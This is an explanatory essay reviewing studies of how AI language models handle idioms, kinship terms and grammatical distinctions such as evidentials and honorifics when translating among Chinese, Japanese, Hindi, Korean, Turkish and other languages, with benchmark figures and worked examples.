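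In a second example, the translation lost more. A character complains that Baoyu, the novel's young hero, is a lampstand some eighteen feet tall that lights up other people but not itself. This is a traditional two-part saying, in which the first half gives an image and the second half explains it. It means that Baoyu sees other people's faults but never examines his own. Claude Sonnet 4 translated it as saying only that Baoyu understands other people well but doesn't understand himself. This drops the lampstand and the humor, and "understands other people well" turns half of the complaint into a compliment. A Japanese reader would have no reason to suspect these changes.

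Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced the same saying with a Japanese proverb, "it is dark at the foot of the lampstand." The proverb keeps the lamp and the idea of not seeing what is close by, but drops the light that falls on everyone else. Ito used the proverb too, but only as a note after a literal translation. Both DeepSeek models wrote that the lamp lights other people but leaves its own feet in the dark, which Wang and Di consider an error because it reads as a remark about lighting.

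Wang and Di also sorted all the translations by strategy. More than 80% relied on domestication or foreignization alone, and domestication was clearly more common, especially among reasoning models. Mixed strategies, such as Ito's literal translation with a note, were infrequent. This difference may account for part of Ito's lead. The raters could also probably guess from the notes which version was the published one, and raters may give a recognizable classic some extra respect.

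The preference for domestication was not uniform. The novel has a proverb that even a clever wife can't make porridge without rice, and six of the eight models kept both the rice and the porridge. DeepSeek-R1 substituted a Japanese saying that you can't wave sleeves you don't have. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that you can't do business without capital, which keeps the logic but replaces cooking with business.

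Staying close to the source also caused losses. In one scene, people outside a window hear the company inside "praising three and commending four", which means giving a great deal of praise. Five models kept the numbers, and three of those made them head counts, so the speakers praise three people and then four more. The other three models conveyed the meaning but lost the phrase's rhythm. Ito used a repetitive Japanese construction that kept both the meaning and the rhythm. Readers are likely to notice that the head counts are odd, but nothing looks wrong in the sentence about Baoyu's understanding.

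### Students, professors and automatic scores

Only the Japanese raters scored readability. Students gave Ito's translation an average of 3.70, lower than some models' scores, while professors gave it 4.52. Interviews afterwards suggested that students wanted easy, fluent Japanese, while professors wanted a style that suited an old novel, even if it took more effort to read. Models tend to write fairly colloquial Japanese, which the students liked.

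Raters also differed by nationality. Chinese raters cared more about faithfulness to Chinese culture, and Japanese raters about whether the result suited Japanese readers. The two groups disagreed about how culturally appropriate particular models were, but neither was consistently stricter. All four groups nevertheless ranked the models in much the same order. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the exact gap in ratings between the models and Ito, which depends partly on how many professors are on the panel. The graduate students who selected the passages also took part in the rating, so the raters were not fully independent of the test.

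Automatic scoring was poor at reproducing the human ranking of the eight models. Eight models form 28 pairs, and random guessing would order about 14 of them correctly. xCOMET, a neural scorer, and two AI judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the human ranking on roughly 17 to 19 pairs. BLEU, an older measure that counts word sequences shared with the reference translation, was barely better than guessing. All four were nearly useless on individual passages, because passages with similar automatic scores often got very different ratings from people. Anyone who used such a score to pick out the translations that need checking would miss many of them.

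### Six novels in twelve directions

This weakness matters for a second, broader study, because an AI model did most of its scoring. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a test called CanMT from *Huckleberry Finn*, *The Great Gatsby*, *Anna Karenina*, *Don Quixote*, Kawabata's *The Old Capital* and Yu Hua's *To Live*. They aligned the novels with published translations sentence by sentence, used language models to find culture-specific items, and had people remove bad pairs. The test has 1,470 sentence pairs in twelve directions among English, Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and Russian, including Chinese to Japanese.

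GPT-5-nano scored each translation from 1 to 7 for contextual accuracy, cultural adaptation, functional equivalence, fidelity and naturalness. Unlike the AI judges in the Chinese-Japanese study, it could compare each translation with the published one. Yuan and colleagues checked its scores against those of two professional annotators in each translation direction and found that they matched the annotators' scores about as well as the annotators' scores matched each other. But the researchers left out the sentences on which the annotators differed most, which makes the judge look somewhat better than it is. The scores are good enough for comparing averages over many sentences, but not for judging the translation of a single sentence.

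xAI's Grok-4.1, from late 2025, had the best average score at 5.18, and GPT-4, from 2023, was close behind at 5.14. Small differences at the top mean little, since DeepSeek-V3.2 came first in a second run with less randomness. Google Translate scored 4.50, and NLLB-200, the dedicated translation system from 2022, scored only 3.10. Larger models did better within a family, with Qwen2.5 scores rising from 4.10 for the smallest model to 4.91 for the largest. Reasoning raised scores by 0.09 to 0.18 points in all five models that Yuan and colleagues tested with and without it, with the largest gain in fidelity and the smallest in naturalness.

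Some types of item were much harder to translate than others, and their order partly matches the Chinese-Japanese results. Geographic and ecological terms had the highest contextual accuracy, at 5.03, followed by organizations and institutions (4.88), material culture (4.64), social customs (4.58), and idioms, proverbs, allusions and wordplay (4.39). The Yangtze has a settled name in English, but an idiom may have several possible equivalents or none, and its literal wording can mislead. In one sentence from *To Live*, the narrator recalls that his father called him hopeless from childhood. The Chinese idiom for "hopeless" literally means "beyond the help of medicine", and one model wrote "I was raised without medicine, my mother said." This lost the judgment on the boy and replaced his father with his mother. It is a mistranslation rather than flattening, but it begins with the same difficulty.

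Yuan and colleagues also tested whether naming one of Newmark's two methods in the prompt changes the result. In the communicative prompt, they asked for natural, engaging prose and allowed the model to adapt idioms and culture-specific items. In the semantic prompt, they asked it to stay close to the wording and avoid unnecessary adaptation. With the communicative prompt, naturalness rose in eleven of the twelve setups. GPT-4o gained 0.33 points in naturalness and lost 0.16 in fidelity, as Newmark's theory would predict. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the exception, scoring lower on all five scales and losing 0.35 points in fidelity.

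The semantic prompt made the text less natural in eleven setups and did little for contextual accuracy, which fell in three setups and rose by at most 0.13 points (for GPT-4o). The communicative prompt also did little for cultural adaptation, which rose in seven setups and fell in five, by no more than 0.1 points. A general request to be faithful or to sound natural therefore changes a translation's style far more than how well the model handles particular expressions. That is understandable, because neither prompt told the model which words needed attention or what they meant.

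### Knowing a translation and using it

A model may mistranslate an expression because it lacks knowledge of its meaning or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. To distinguish these causes, Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4o to write multiple-choice questions about the culture-specific items, each with one acceptable translation and three misleading ones. They then compared each model's answers with its translations.

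The largest Qwen2.5 model translated better when it knew what the expressions meant. It averaged 5.11 for contextual accuracy on sentences where it had answered every question correctly, and 4.52 on the rest. But some translations were poor even when the model had chosen the right answer. In one example, a Chinese speaker remarks that women all have one *xinyan*, literally "heart-eye", and that nobody can change their minds once they have decided. The published translation says that women are stubborn. The model chose "stubbornness" over "inner wisdom" and "mind's eye", but then translated the sentence as "Women are all heart-eyed", which sounds more like infatuation.

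The multiple-choice test probably overstates how much the models know. Picking "stubbornness" from four options is easier than thinking of it, especially when another option is as implausible as "eyes in one's heart". Still, the example shows that a bad translation doesn't prove the model was incapable of a better one.

Yuan and colleagues took the sentences on which five strong models had scored worst and had each model translate them twice more. For contextual accuracy, between 42% and 51% of the low-scoring cases stayed at 3 or below in all three attempts, and the rest scored higher at least once. Some failures are therefore stable weaknesses, while others depend on which words the model happened to generate. Claude Opus 5.5 rhymed the wolf's couplet only after some help, so a newer model's first attempt can also fall short of its ability.

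### Why the two studies seem to conflict

Wang and Di found that models prefer domestication, while Yuan and colleagues found that models' default output is closer to semantic, source-oriented translation. These findings don't contradict each other because they describe different things.

The two studies differ partly in the size of the unit they examine. Wang and Di focused on how the bun was translated, and their definition of domestication includes replacing a specific image with a general term. Yuan and colleagues compared whole sentences, and by that measure a translation that changes one word and keeps everything else is close to its source. o4-mini's version of the bun sentence follows the Chinese clause by clause and changes only the bun, so it can count as domesticated in the first study and source-oriented in the second.

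In the second study, Yuan and colleagues also measured a relative distance. They translated the same sentences with no stated strategy, with the semantic prompt and with the communicative prompt, then calculated how similar the results were. The default translations were usually more similar to the semantic ones, but the communicative prompt allowed rewording, so it naturally produced the biggest changes. Default translations can therefore be closer to the semantic version and still replace many culture-specific items.

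The two studies also used different material. Wang and Di selected passages for their cultural content and used a language pair where the target language often has a ready-made idiom that is easy to substitute. CanMT covers twelve translation directions, and its Chinese sentences come from a 1990s novel. Only one model, DeepSeek-R1, appears in both studies.

The most likely explanation is that these models usually follow a sentence's structure and general meaning but often replace its most culturally loaded expression with something familiar. Nobody has confirmed this directly, which would require labeling what happened to each item in CanMT's translations. Until then, an editor can't safely assume that a translation that follows its source closely has also kept the words that matter most.

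### Puns in marketing emails

A study of advertising gives some independent support for this order of difficulty. In *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate five English marketing emails, including one with the subject line "Will you brie mine?", into 15 languages. Five native speakers of each language rated the translated emails and 25 selected expressions on a scale from 0 to 3. Holidays averaged 2.20 and other cultural concepts 2.19, but idioms averaged only 1.65 and puns 1.45. The models also left idioms in English more often than any other type of expression. GPT-5, from 2025, had the best average for whole emails, at 2.10, though it was not reliably better than the next two models.

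The test contained only four idioms and four puns. It also had no human translation for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the low score for puns is due to the models. A skilled copywriter might do no better with "feline good" in Korean, or might replace the joke with a new one. The prompt asked for an email for use in a particular country, so some adaptation was welcome.

The authors work for Appen, a company that sells training data and human evaluation to AI developers, and they conclude that models need more culturally informed training data. That commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about their recommendation. It matters less for their ranking of expressions, which puts idioms near the bottom, as the other two studies do. The main text also lists one of the models as Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the appendix lists it as Claude Sonnet 4.

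### Mathematics problems that models had to adapt

The mathematics problems that Suchdev and Lovato examined should be considered separately, because the model was supposed to replace American details. The prompt told the model to act as an elementary school teacher and adapt each problem to the pupils' culture, so changing dollars to euros was a success.

Suchdev and Lovato listed the names, foods, places and other details in the 60 English problems and tracked each one through every translation, which gave 6,489 cases. They recorded whether the model had kept the detail, replaced it with a local one of the same kind, made it more general, turned it into a different kind of thing, or left it out. Models replaced 96% of personal names and 94% of currency names with local ones. They always kept flowers, vehicle parts and meals such as breakfast. But they kept only 6% of baked goods and replaced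 19% with a local equivalent. They made the other three-quarters or so more general, turned them into a different kind of thing, or left them out.

Besides names, life events and cooking terms also lost some variety, as did money in the Urdu and Sindhi versions. All three models handled a detail in the same general way in 62.5% of cases, but they agreed on the result in only 33.5%. In Italian, for example, one model might replace Sarah with Giulia and another with Sofia or Chiara. Each model had its own small stock of replacements, so a school that used only one model would see the same names again and again.

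Two features of the method may exaggerate the loss. Suchdev and Lovato translated the replacements back into English with Google Translate before counting them, which can merge two different words into one. This could well affect the result for foods, but is much less likely to explain the result for names. The study also had no human adaptations for comparison. A teacher who rewrote 60 problems for one class might reuse a few names too. But a teacher can see which names have already been used, while a model that receives the problems one at a time has no record of its earlier choices.

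Some of the replacements were specific but wrong. One Bengali version, meant for pupils in India, replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla", the national anthem of Bangladesh. Bengalis in India also know the song, which the poet Rabindranath Tagore wrote, but the choice fits a pattern, since the models often used Bangladeshi money in versions for these pupils. In Urdu and Sindhi, models turned an Easter egg hunt into an egg-hunting competition on Eid, although hunting for eggs is not an Eid custom.

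Suchdev and Lovato did not rate how suitable each replacement was, and neither of the two people who labeled the data knew Bengali, Italian or Sicilian, though they asked colleagues about doubtful cases. The figures are therefore better evidence of the replacements' variety than of their quality, and mistakes like the Eid eggs may be more common than the examples suggest. A teacher who checks only the answer will miss these mistakes, because the arithmetic still works.

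## Kinship terms

A Hindi-speaking woman who is pregnant with a boy tells a doctor, through a translation app, that her *mama* (mother's brother) has hemophilia. Boys inherit the usual forms of hemophilia from their mothers, so an affected maternal uncle of hers suggests the baby may be at risk, while an affected paternal uncle usually doesn't. If the app writes "my uncle", the doctor has to ask which uncle, and may not think to. The app has flattened the term, since "my mother's brother" would have kept the distinction with one more word.

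Kin terms are easier to study than idioms and puns, because anyone can write out exactly what they mean. They also appear in plain sentences that look easy to translate, so users have little reason to check the translations.

### How languages divide relatives

In *Recognized but Not Produced*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) compiled kin terms in Hindi, Korean and Tamil and had two native speakers of each language check them. The terms for uncles and grandparents show how much the three languages differ from English and from one another.

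| Relative | English | Hindi | Korean | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father's elder brother | uncle | tau | keun-abeoji | periyappa |
| Father's younger brother | uncle | chacha | samchon | chithappa |
| Mother's brother | uncle | mama | oe-samchon | mama, maaman |
| Father's sister's husband | uncle | phupha | gomobu | mama, attan |
| Mother's sister's husband | uncle | mausa | imobu | mama, chithappa |
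| Father's father | grandfather | dadaji | harabeoji | thatha |
| Mother's father | grandfather | nanaji | oe-harabeoji | thatha |
| Father's mother | grandmother | dadi | halmeoni | paati |
| Mother's mother | grandmother | nani | oe-halmeoni | paati, ammayee |

Every Hindi term in the table shows the side of the family. Korean often marks the mother's side with the prefix *oe-*, "outside", while Tamil has one word for both grandfathers. All three languages distinguish a father's older brothers from his younger ones, and the Korean and Tamil words for an older one literally mean "big father". Hindi and Korean also separate uncles by blood from uncles by marriage. English marks only the relative's sex here, except in "cousin", which can refer to either sex.

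Some kinship terms depend on the speaker. A Korean man calls his elder brother *hyung*, while a woman calls hers *oppa*. The Hindi *nanad* means a husband's sister, so only someone with a husband has a *nanad*. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) models how naming systems could emerge, and it therefore uses two speakers, Alice and Bob.

Other languages make distinctions that don't appear in the table. *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects* (Khalilia, Bella and colleagues, 2023) records a term for a "breastfeeding brother", a boy nursed by the same woman, in all seven Arabic dialects it covers. Banjarese, a language of Borneo, has separate words for a parent's eldest and second-eldest siblings. According to *BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026), some Bangla terms differ between Hindu and Muslim families. Bangla speakers also use kin terms for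 people outside the family. *Chacha*, which in Bangla means any brother of one's father, can be a polite way to address an older stranger, and the literal translation "my father's brother" would then be wrong.

English kinship terms are sometimes more specific than those of other languages. Indonesian *kakak* means an elder sibling of either sex, so translating "elder sister" as *kakak* loses the sibling's sex. In what anthropologists call a Hawaiian system, a father and his brothers share one term, where English has "father" and "uncle".

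### Into English and out of it

English uses "uncle" for both the Hindi *mama* (mother's brother) and *chacha* (father's younger brother), so translation can merge them. If a memoir describes a quarrel between the two, "my uncle quarreled with my uncle" is so odd that an editor would fix it. But if the *mama* appears in the first chapter and the *chacha* in the ninth, readers may take them for the same man, and they can't recover the difference from the English. A translator can usually prevent this by writing "my mother's brother" once and then using his name or the Hindi word.

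Translating "uncle" from English into Hindi causes the opposite of flattening, because the translation is more specific than the source. "My uncle called" doesn't specify which uncle, so a translator who uses any of the five Hindi words adds a fact that the author didn't give. A reader who sees *chacha* will believe the caller was the father's younger brother. The added detail is just as hard to notice as flattening. A human translator can look for clues elsewhere in the text or ask the author. A system that receives only the sentence has to guess, ask, or offer several options.

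Sometimes the two languages also classify relatives by different rules. Under a Hawaiian system, a mother's sister counts as a mother. An English translator can convey the biological relationship with "aunt" or the family's classification with "mother", but neither word conveys both. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Kinship Data Benchmark for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested whether models can apply such rules. They generated family trees, described them in English and asked six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, who was related to whom. All six scored 11 to 17 points lower on five systems that regroup biological relatives than on two that don't. The benchmark tested reasoning in English rather than translation, but a translator who gets the classification wrong will also struggle to explain it in a note.

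### A younger elder brother

In 2022, *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* introduced a database of 198 kinship concepts, with 1,911 words and 37,370 lexical gaps (concepts a language has no word for) across 699 languages. The researchers combined features such as the relative's sex, the speaker's sex, relative age, and the chain of parents, siblings and children between two people, and kept only the combinations for which they had evidence in real languages. They identified the gaps using patterns published by the anthropologist George Murdock in 1970, Wiktionary entries and native speakers of ten languages. Speakers who checked the gaps inferred from Wiktionary confirmed 99.7% of them, but the inference rules had missed about 15% of the actual gaps.

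The researchers also tested translation out of English. On 20 December 2021, they gave Google Translate the sentence "My brother is three years younger than me." The Russian translation was correct, because Russian has a general word for "brother". Hungarian, Japanese, Korean and Mongolian don't, and all four translations meant "My *elder* brother is three years younger than me." The Korean translation used *hyung*, which also implied that the speaker was male.

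The system could have avoided these errors, since the sentence gives the brother's relative age and all four languages can express "younger brother". "My brother called" would be harder to translate because it doesn't say whether he is older or younger. For cases without an exact equivalent, the researchers suggest a broader word, such as the Hungarian *testvér*, "sibling", because losing a little information does less harm than adding something false. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't work in Mongolian, which has no word for "sibling" either.

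They then translated 50 English sentences containing kin terms into the same five languages. They scored each error by counting the steps in their hierarchy between the intended concept and the translated one, so translating "younger brother" as "elder brother" counts as two. The average error over all sentences ranged from 0.34 for Russian to 1.12 for Mongolian. In every language, the average was higher for sentences with a lexical gap, but each language had only 6 to 19 of them.

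Khalilia and colleagues reported similar mistakes in 2023. Google Translate turned "his cousin gave birth to a twin" into an Arabic sentence in which the son of his father's brother gave birth. The English rules out a man, but it doesn't show which of the four Arabic terms for a female cousin applies, so a careful translator would still have to guess. In Javanese, "my sister is ten years older than me" became "my younger sibling is ten years older than me".

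Their main work was extending the database to seven Arabic dialects and three languages of Indonesia. They collected 223 terms and 1,619 gaps, and found 22 concepts that the earlier list lacked. The Arabic dialects had less in common than the researchers expected. All seven have a term for only 47% of the concepts named in the dialect with the most terms. A request to translate a kin term "into Arabic" may therefore be too vague to have one right answer. However, one native speaker supplied the terms for each dialect and an expert then checked them, so some of the differences may be between individuals rather than dialects.

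Researchers have also tried to find lexical gaps automatically. In *Translation-based Lexicalization Generation and Lexical Gap Detection*, Li, Hauer and colleagues (2024) used machine translation to list kinship terms and gaps, and their method was more accurate than ChatGPT. Kinship suits this work because its concepts form a clear hierarchy. Jung and colleagues point out that emotions have no agreed hierarchy, so methods that work for kinship terms may not work for emotion terms.

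Nobody seems to have published a retest of the 2021 and 2023 sentences on systems from late 2026. The errors are good examples of what can go wrong, but they don't show how often it still does.

### Birthday greetings and wedding invitations

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Pardasani and Singh's benchmark of September 2026. They asked five open-weight (downloadable) models to write short birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. The prompts were in English and described the recipient, for example as "my father's elder brother". The benchmark tests generation rather than translation, but the models still had to turn an English description into the right term, which is also a step in translating out of English.

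The benchmark covers 25 relations. About half the prompts stated the relation in full, and the rest used a vague word such as "uncle". With three runs of each prompt, the models produced 4,500 outputs, 2,310 of them for fully stated relations. A program marked an output correct if it contained an accepted term in the language's own script. On fully stated relations, GLM-5.1 scored highest at 72.29% correct, and Llama-3.3-70B scored lowest at 24.24%.

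| Model | Hindi | Korean | Tamil | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 72.7% | 77.2% | 66.7% | 72.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 54.7% | 48.8% | 42.7% | 48.7% |
| Sarvam-M | 45.3% | 30.2% | 46.7% | 40.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.3% | 42.0% | 31.3% | 35.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.3% | 0% | 35.3% | 24.2% |

Terms for relatives by marriage were among the hardest for the models. They produced an accepted term for a husband's sister's husband in only 4% of attempts, and for a younger sister's husband in 7%. But they produced one for an elder brother's wife in 58%, so marriage alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

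Two of the models also took a multiple-choice test on the same relations. GPT-OSS-120B chose the right term from four options in 90.67% of cases but produced it in only 36.00% of the matching attempts. Llama-3.3-70B chose correctly in 77.92% and produced the term in 24.24%. As with the "heart-eyed" women in CanMT, a multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, and many of the wrong options here were easy to rule out, so the gap may not mean that the models know the words and fail to use them. For "father's younger brother" in Tamil, all three wrong options were terms for women, though GPT-OSS-120B still picked one of them, the word for a husband's sister.

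Sijan and colleagues wrote 345 Bangla puzzles with harder options, where the wrong answers test whether a model has confused the side of the family or the generation. Llama-3.3-70B solved 51%, where guessing would give 25%. This score isn't directly comparable with its 78% on the easier test, because the puzzles also require several steps of reasoning, but it suggests that easy options inflated the earlier score. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 92% and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89%. Both are closed models from 2025, so the best systems could already choose most of these terms correctly that year. Pardasani and Singh tested no closed models, so it's unclear how reliably such models write the terms without a list to choose from.

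Llama-3.3-70B's gap between choosing the right kinship term and producing it partly reflects a problem with Korean script. The model picked the right Korean option every time, but it wrote all 162 of its Korean messages for fully stated relations in Latin letters, often with an English translation attached. Excluding Korean, it chose correctly in 66% of cases and produced the term in 37%, which narrows the gap from 54 points to 29. GPT-OSS-120B always used the right script, so script does not explain its 55-point gap.

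The matching program rejects valid regional forms that aren't on its list, and it accepts a correct term that appears only in an explanation, even if the greeting itself uses the wrong one. It also ignores word boundaries, so *oe-halmeoni*, a mother's mother, would pass as *halmeoni*, a father's mother. Nobody checked a sample of outputs by hand, so the error rate is unknown. These errors probably don't explain the whole gap between GLM-5.1 and the weaker models, since the same program scored them all.

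### Which wrong words the models wrote

Of the 1,290 failures on fully stated relations, 672 (52%) contained another kinship term from the benchmark's list. Another 27% were in the right script but contained no listed term, and nearly all the rest lacked the requested script. Among failures in the right script, about 65% contained another listed term. That share is only a rough estimate of how often the models named the wrong relative, because a message can properly mention more than one. About 31% of the correct outputs also contained another listed term.

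A model can name the wrong relative without flattening the concept. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the Hindi *dadiji*, father's mother, for a mother's mother, which replaced one specific term with another and made the message false. Its use of *halmeoni* for a Korean *oe-halmeoni*, mother's mother, is closer to flattening because *halmeoni* also means "grandmother" in general. This may not be a fault in a birthday greeting, since many Koreans call either grandmother *halmeoni* to her face. Pardasani and Singh acknowledge that current usage may allow terms that their lists reject.

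In Hindi, the models were better at terms for relatives on the father's side. Pardasani and Singh compared five pairs of matching relatives, such as the two grandmothers or a brother's son and a sister's son. Overall, the models scored 43 points higher on the paternal relatives. Most of this gap came from three models. GPT-OSS-120B had a gap of 90 points, Llama-3.3-70B 67 and Sarvam-M 43, compared with 13 for Kimi-K2.6 and 3 for GLM-5.1.

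The Tamil results help show how large a difference has to be to be meaningful. Four of the five pairs have the same accepted Tamil term on both sides, so a preference for paternal words can't explain a difference between the two sides of those pairs. The models still averaged 9 points higher on the paternal side across all five pairs. The small paternal leads of Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in Hindi could therefore be noise, but the three large leads almost certainly aren't.

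Side of the family affected the results in Korean too, but not always in the father's favor. The average paternal lead was 4 points, which combines large differences in opposite directions. The models did 37 to 40 points better on the father's parents than on the mother's, as one would expect if they sometimes left off the prefix *oe-*. They did 43 points worse on a father's sister (*gomo*) than on a mother's sister (*imo*).

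Sijan and colleagues found a different imbalance in Bangla. Models often mixed up Hindu and Muslim kin terms, and the errors were significantly lopsided in 11 of the 12 models. Most often, a model used a Muslim term where the prompt described a Hindu speaker or gave a Hindu name. Each model made only 24 to 65 such errors, but in Bangladesh, where most people are Muslim, a Hindu user would be more likely than a Muslim user to get the wrong community's word.

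The prompts that mentioned only "my uncle" or "my grandmother" can't measure accuracy, because the program allowed just one relation for each prompt when the English left several open. It accepted 33% of the answers. A model that always wrote *chacha* for "uncle" would fail for four of the five Hindi uncles, and one that listed all five terms would pass every time. These prompts could show whether a model asks which uncle is meant, offers alternatives, or silently picks one. Pardasani and Singh propose sorting the answers this way in future work. That would be more useful than the score to a user who can't read Hindi, because a model that asks gives the user a chance to prevent the mistake.

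## Distinctions that grammar requires

A translator who puts "my uncle called" into Hindi has to decide which uncle it was. Grammar forces similar decisions even when the words are ordinary. In a 1959 essay on translation, Roman Jakobson gave the example "I hired a worker." A Russian translator has to choose between *rabotnik*, a male worker, and *rabotnitsa*, a female one, and between verb forms that show whether the hiring was complete. English speakers have to choose between "a worker" and "the worker", which Russian speakers don't. Jakobson concluded that languages differ mainly in what they must convey, not in what they can. English speakers can still say that the worker was a woman, but their grammar doesn't require it.

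Distinctions that grammar requires come up far more often than a word like *sobremesa*. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "She is a doctor", which becomes *vah chikitsak hai* in Hindi, or *ve chikitsak hain* if the speaker wants to show respect. The translator has to choose a level of respect, and the doctor's sex is lost because both pronouns can mean "he" or "she". Anyone who translates the sentence back into English has to guess the sex and has no natural way to express the respect. Jakobson warned that translating an isolated sentence back and forth between two languages could destroy its original content, but added that a richer context reduces the loss.

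| Distinction | Example | What plain English leaves out | English sentence that forces a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the speaker knows | Turkish *gördü*, "saw"; *görmüş*, "apparently saw" | Whether the knowledge is indirect | "Ahmet saw Ali." |
| Inclusive and exclusive "we" | Indonesian *kita*, "we, including you"; *kami*, "we, but not you" | Whether the listener belongs to the group | "We leave at noon." |
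| Polite and familiar address | Spanish *usted* and *tú*, "you" | How formal the speaker is being | "Are you ready?" |
| Honorifics | Hindi *ve … hain* and *vah … hai*, "she is" | Respect for the person described | "She is a doctor." |
| Gender | Russian *rabotnik* and *rabotnitsa*, "worker" | The worker's sex | "I hired a worker." |
| Dual number | Arabic *akhawān*, "two brothers"; *ikhwa*, "three or more brothers" | Whether there are exactly two | "She has brothers." |

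### Adding a word or making a guess

English can express most of these distinctions in a few words, such as "apparently", "you and I" or "two brothers", so a translator who drops one usually had an alternative. But the source may repeat the marker in every sentence, and a translation that did the same would be hard to read. A sensible translator spells out the distinction only where it matters.

A translator who correctly writes "two men" at the start can still lose the distinction later in the text. Suppose a written statement in Standard Arabic describes two men arguing with some shopkeepers until the police arrive. If the next verb is *harabā*, "the two of them fled", only the two men ran away. The translation "they fled" could include the shopkeepers.

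Translating out of English is harder, as with the Hindi words for "uncle". Jakobson pointed out that someone translating "She has brothers" into a language with a dual must either choose between dual and plural or write the accurate but absurd "either two or more than two brothers". A Spanish translation of "Are you ready?" can't avoid the choice even that awkwardly, because it has to address the listener either formally or informally.

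Some languages combine several distinctions in one word. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of 53 language models in 30 languages, includes a sample sentence that begins with the Fijian *keitou*, glossed in English as "we". *Keitou* refers to the speaker and a few others, but not the listener. Fijian has six words for "we", which differ by the size of the group and whether it includes the listener, so a translator who starts from the English has to choose among them.

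### How a speaker knows

An *evidential* is a grammatical marker of how the speaker knows something. Quechua speakers in Cusco can say that it is raining with *parashanmi* if they see the rain, *parashansi* if somebody told them, and *parashanchá* if they are guessing. Turkish has two past-tense endings, *-DI* and *-mIş* (the capitals mark sounds that vary from word to word). In the traditional account, *-DI* is used for events the speaker witnessed and *-mIş* for hearsay or inference. "Ahmet apparently saw Ali" is therefore a good translation of *Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş*, whereas "I heard that Ahmet saw Ali" rules out inference.

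Turkish speakers don't strictly follow the traditional account. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, had 75 native speakers complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water …" and "According to the lady next door, the water …". The information is secondhand in both, so the traditional account predicts *-mIş*. But among answers that used *-DI* or *-mIş*, 68% had *-DI* when the source was trustworthy and 52% when it wasn't. Speakers evidently use the endings to mark how far they commit themselves to a claim as well as where they got it, so a translator who turned every *-DI* into "I saw that" would often be wrong.

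Karakaş and Şimşek also gave ten downloadable models 200 sentences of this kind. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model from 2025, used *-DI* in 98.5% of its usable answers for trustworthy sources and 88.9% for the others. It shifted in the same direction as people did, but had a much stronger preference for the committed form. One other model shifted reliably the same way, one shifted the opposite way, and the other seven showed no reliable difference or gave too few usable answers to compare.

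Several of the ten models were small ones adapted for Turkish, and none was among the strongest of 2026. The task also involved no translation, but it suggests checking whether translations into Turkish make gossip sound like an official announcement. Readers of these sentences could still have seen the source, because the phrase "according to the lady next door" remained. If a Turkish sentence indicates its source only through *-mIş* and the translator drops it, an English reader has no such clue.

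### Other people's feelings in Japanese

Japanese has a related rule about feelings. *Watashi wa samui* means "I feel cold", but a speaker can't normally say *Haha wa samui* for "My mother feels cold", since only the mother has direct access to the feeling. The speaker has to say *samugatte iru*, "is showing signs of feeling cold", or *samusō da*, "appears to feel cold". A listener may take *Haha wa samui* to mean "I, the mother, am cold." Novels are an exception, because a narrator can know what every character feels.

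In *Inconsistent Tokenizations Cause Language Models to be Perplexed by Japanese Grammar*, Gambardella, Kojima and colleagues (2025) tested the rule in translation. They had two models translate four sentences beginning "My mother is …" into Japanese, about feeling cold, embarrassed, lonely and in pain, and collected 100 translations of each. Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, used an evidential in only 32 of its 400 translations, all of them for "embarrassed". It used the plain form that the rule forbids in 308. The other 60 had the wrong meaning or broken syntax.

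Weblab-10B, a model tuned for Japanese that generally does worse than Llama 3 on Japanese tasks, used an evidential in 137 translations and another acceptable wording in 69. But it broke the rule every time for "lonely" and 94 times out of 100 for pain. Gambardella and colleagues attribute much of this unevenness to how the models split Japanese words into tokens. Their test used one subject and four feelings, and they labeled the answers themselves. They also show one example of GPT-4o making the same mistake, but the study gives no error rate for large models, let alone current ones.

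Llama 3 failed to add an evidential that Japanese needs, and a Japanese reader would notice. This isn't flattening, because the English sentence had no evidential to lose. Translating from Japanese to English, which Gambardella and colleagues did not test, is more likely to hide a loss. If a model translates *Haha wa samugatte iru* as "My mother is cold", the English is faultless, but it states as fact what the Japanese presents as somebody's observation.

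### Respect in Hindi, Bengali and Korean

Honorifics require a social judgment as well as grammatical knowledge. To find out how people make that judgment, Mukherjee and colleagues collected 10,000 Wikipedia articles in Hindi and 10,000 in Bengali, each about a single person, god, animal or fictional character. GPT-4o labeled the opening paragraphs, and its labels matched those of native speakers on 93% of a Hindi sample and 85% of a Bengali one. Honorific forms appeared in 86.6% of the Bengali articles and 77.9% of the Hindi ones.

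Fame, age and sex all affected whether Wikipedia articles used honorifics. Hindi articles used them for roughly 82% of male subjects and 68% of female subjects, compared with 88% and 85% in Bengali. The Bengali article on the education campaigner Malala Yousafzai uses honorifics, but the Hindi one does not. Articles in both languages tended not to use them for children, villains and foreigners. Wikipedia is therefore an awkward standard for a translation system, because a system that matched Hindi Wikipedia perfectly would also show women less respect than men, even when the English source gave no basis for the difference.

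The researchers then tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model received a description of a subject and either wrote a paragraph directly in Hindi or Bengali, or wrote one in English and then translated it. GPT-4o used honorifics in 56.1% of the paragraphs about named subjects that it translated into Hindi. Mukherjee and colleagues compare this with 86.6% for Wikipedia, but they earlier report that figure for Bengali. The Hindi Wikipedia figure is 77.9%, which makes the shortfall about 22 points instead of 30.

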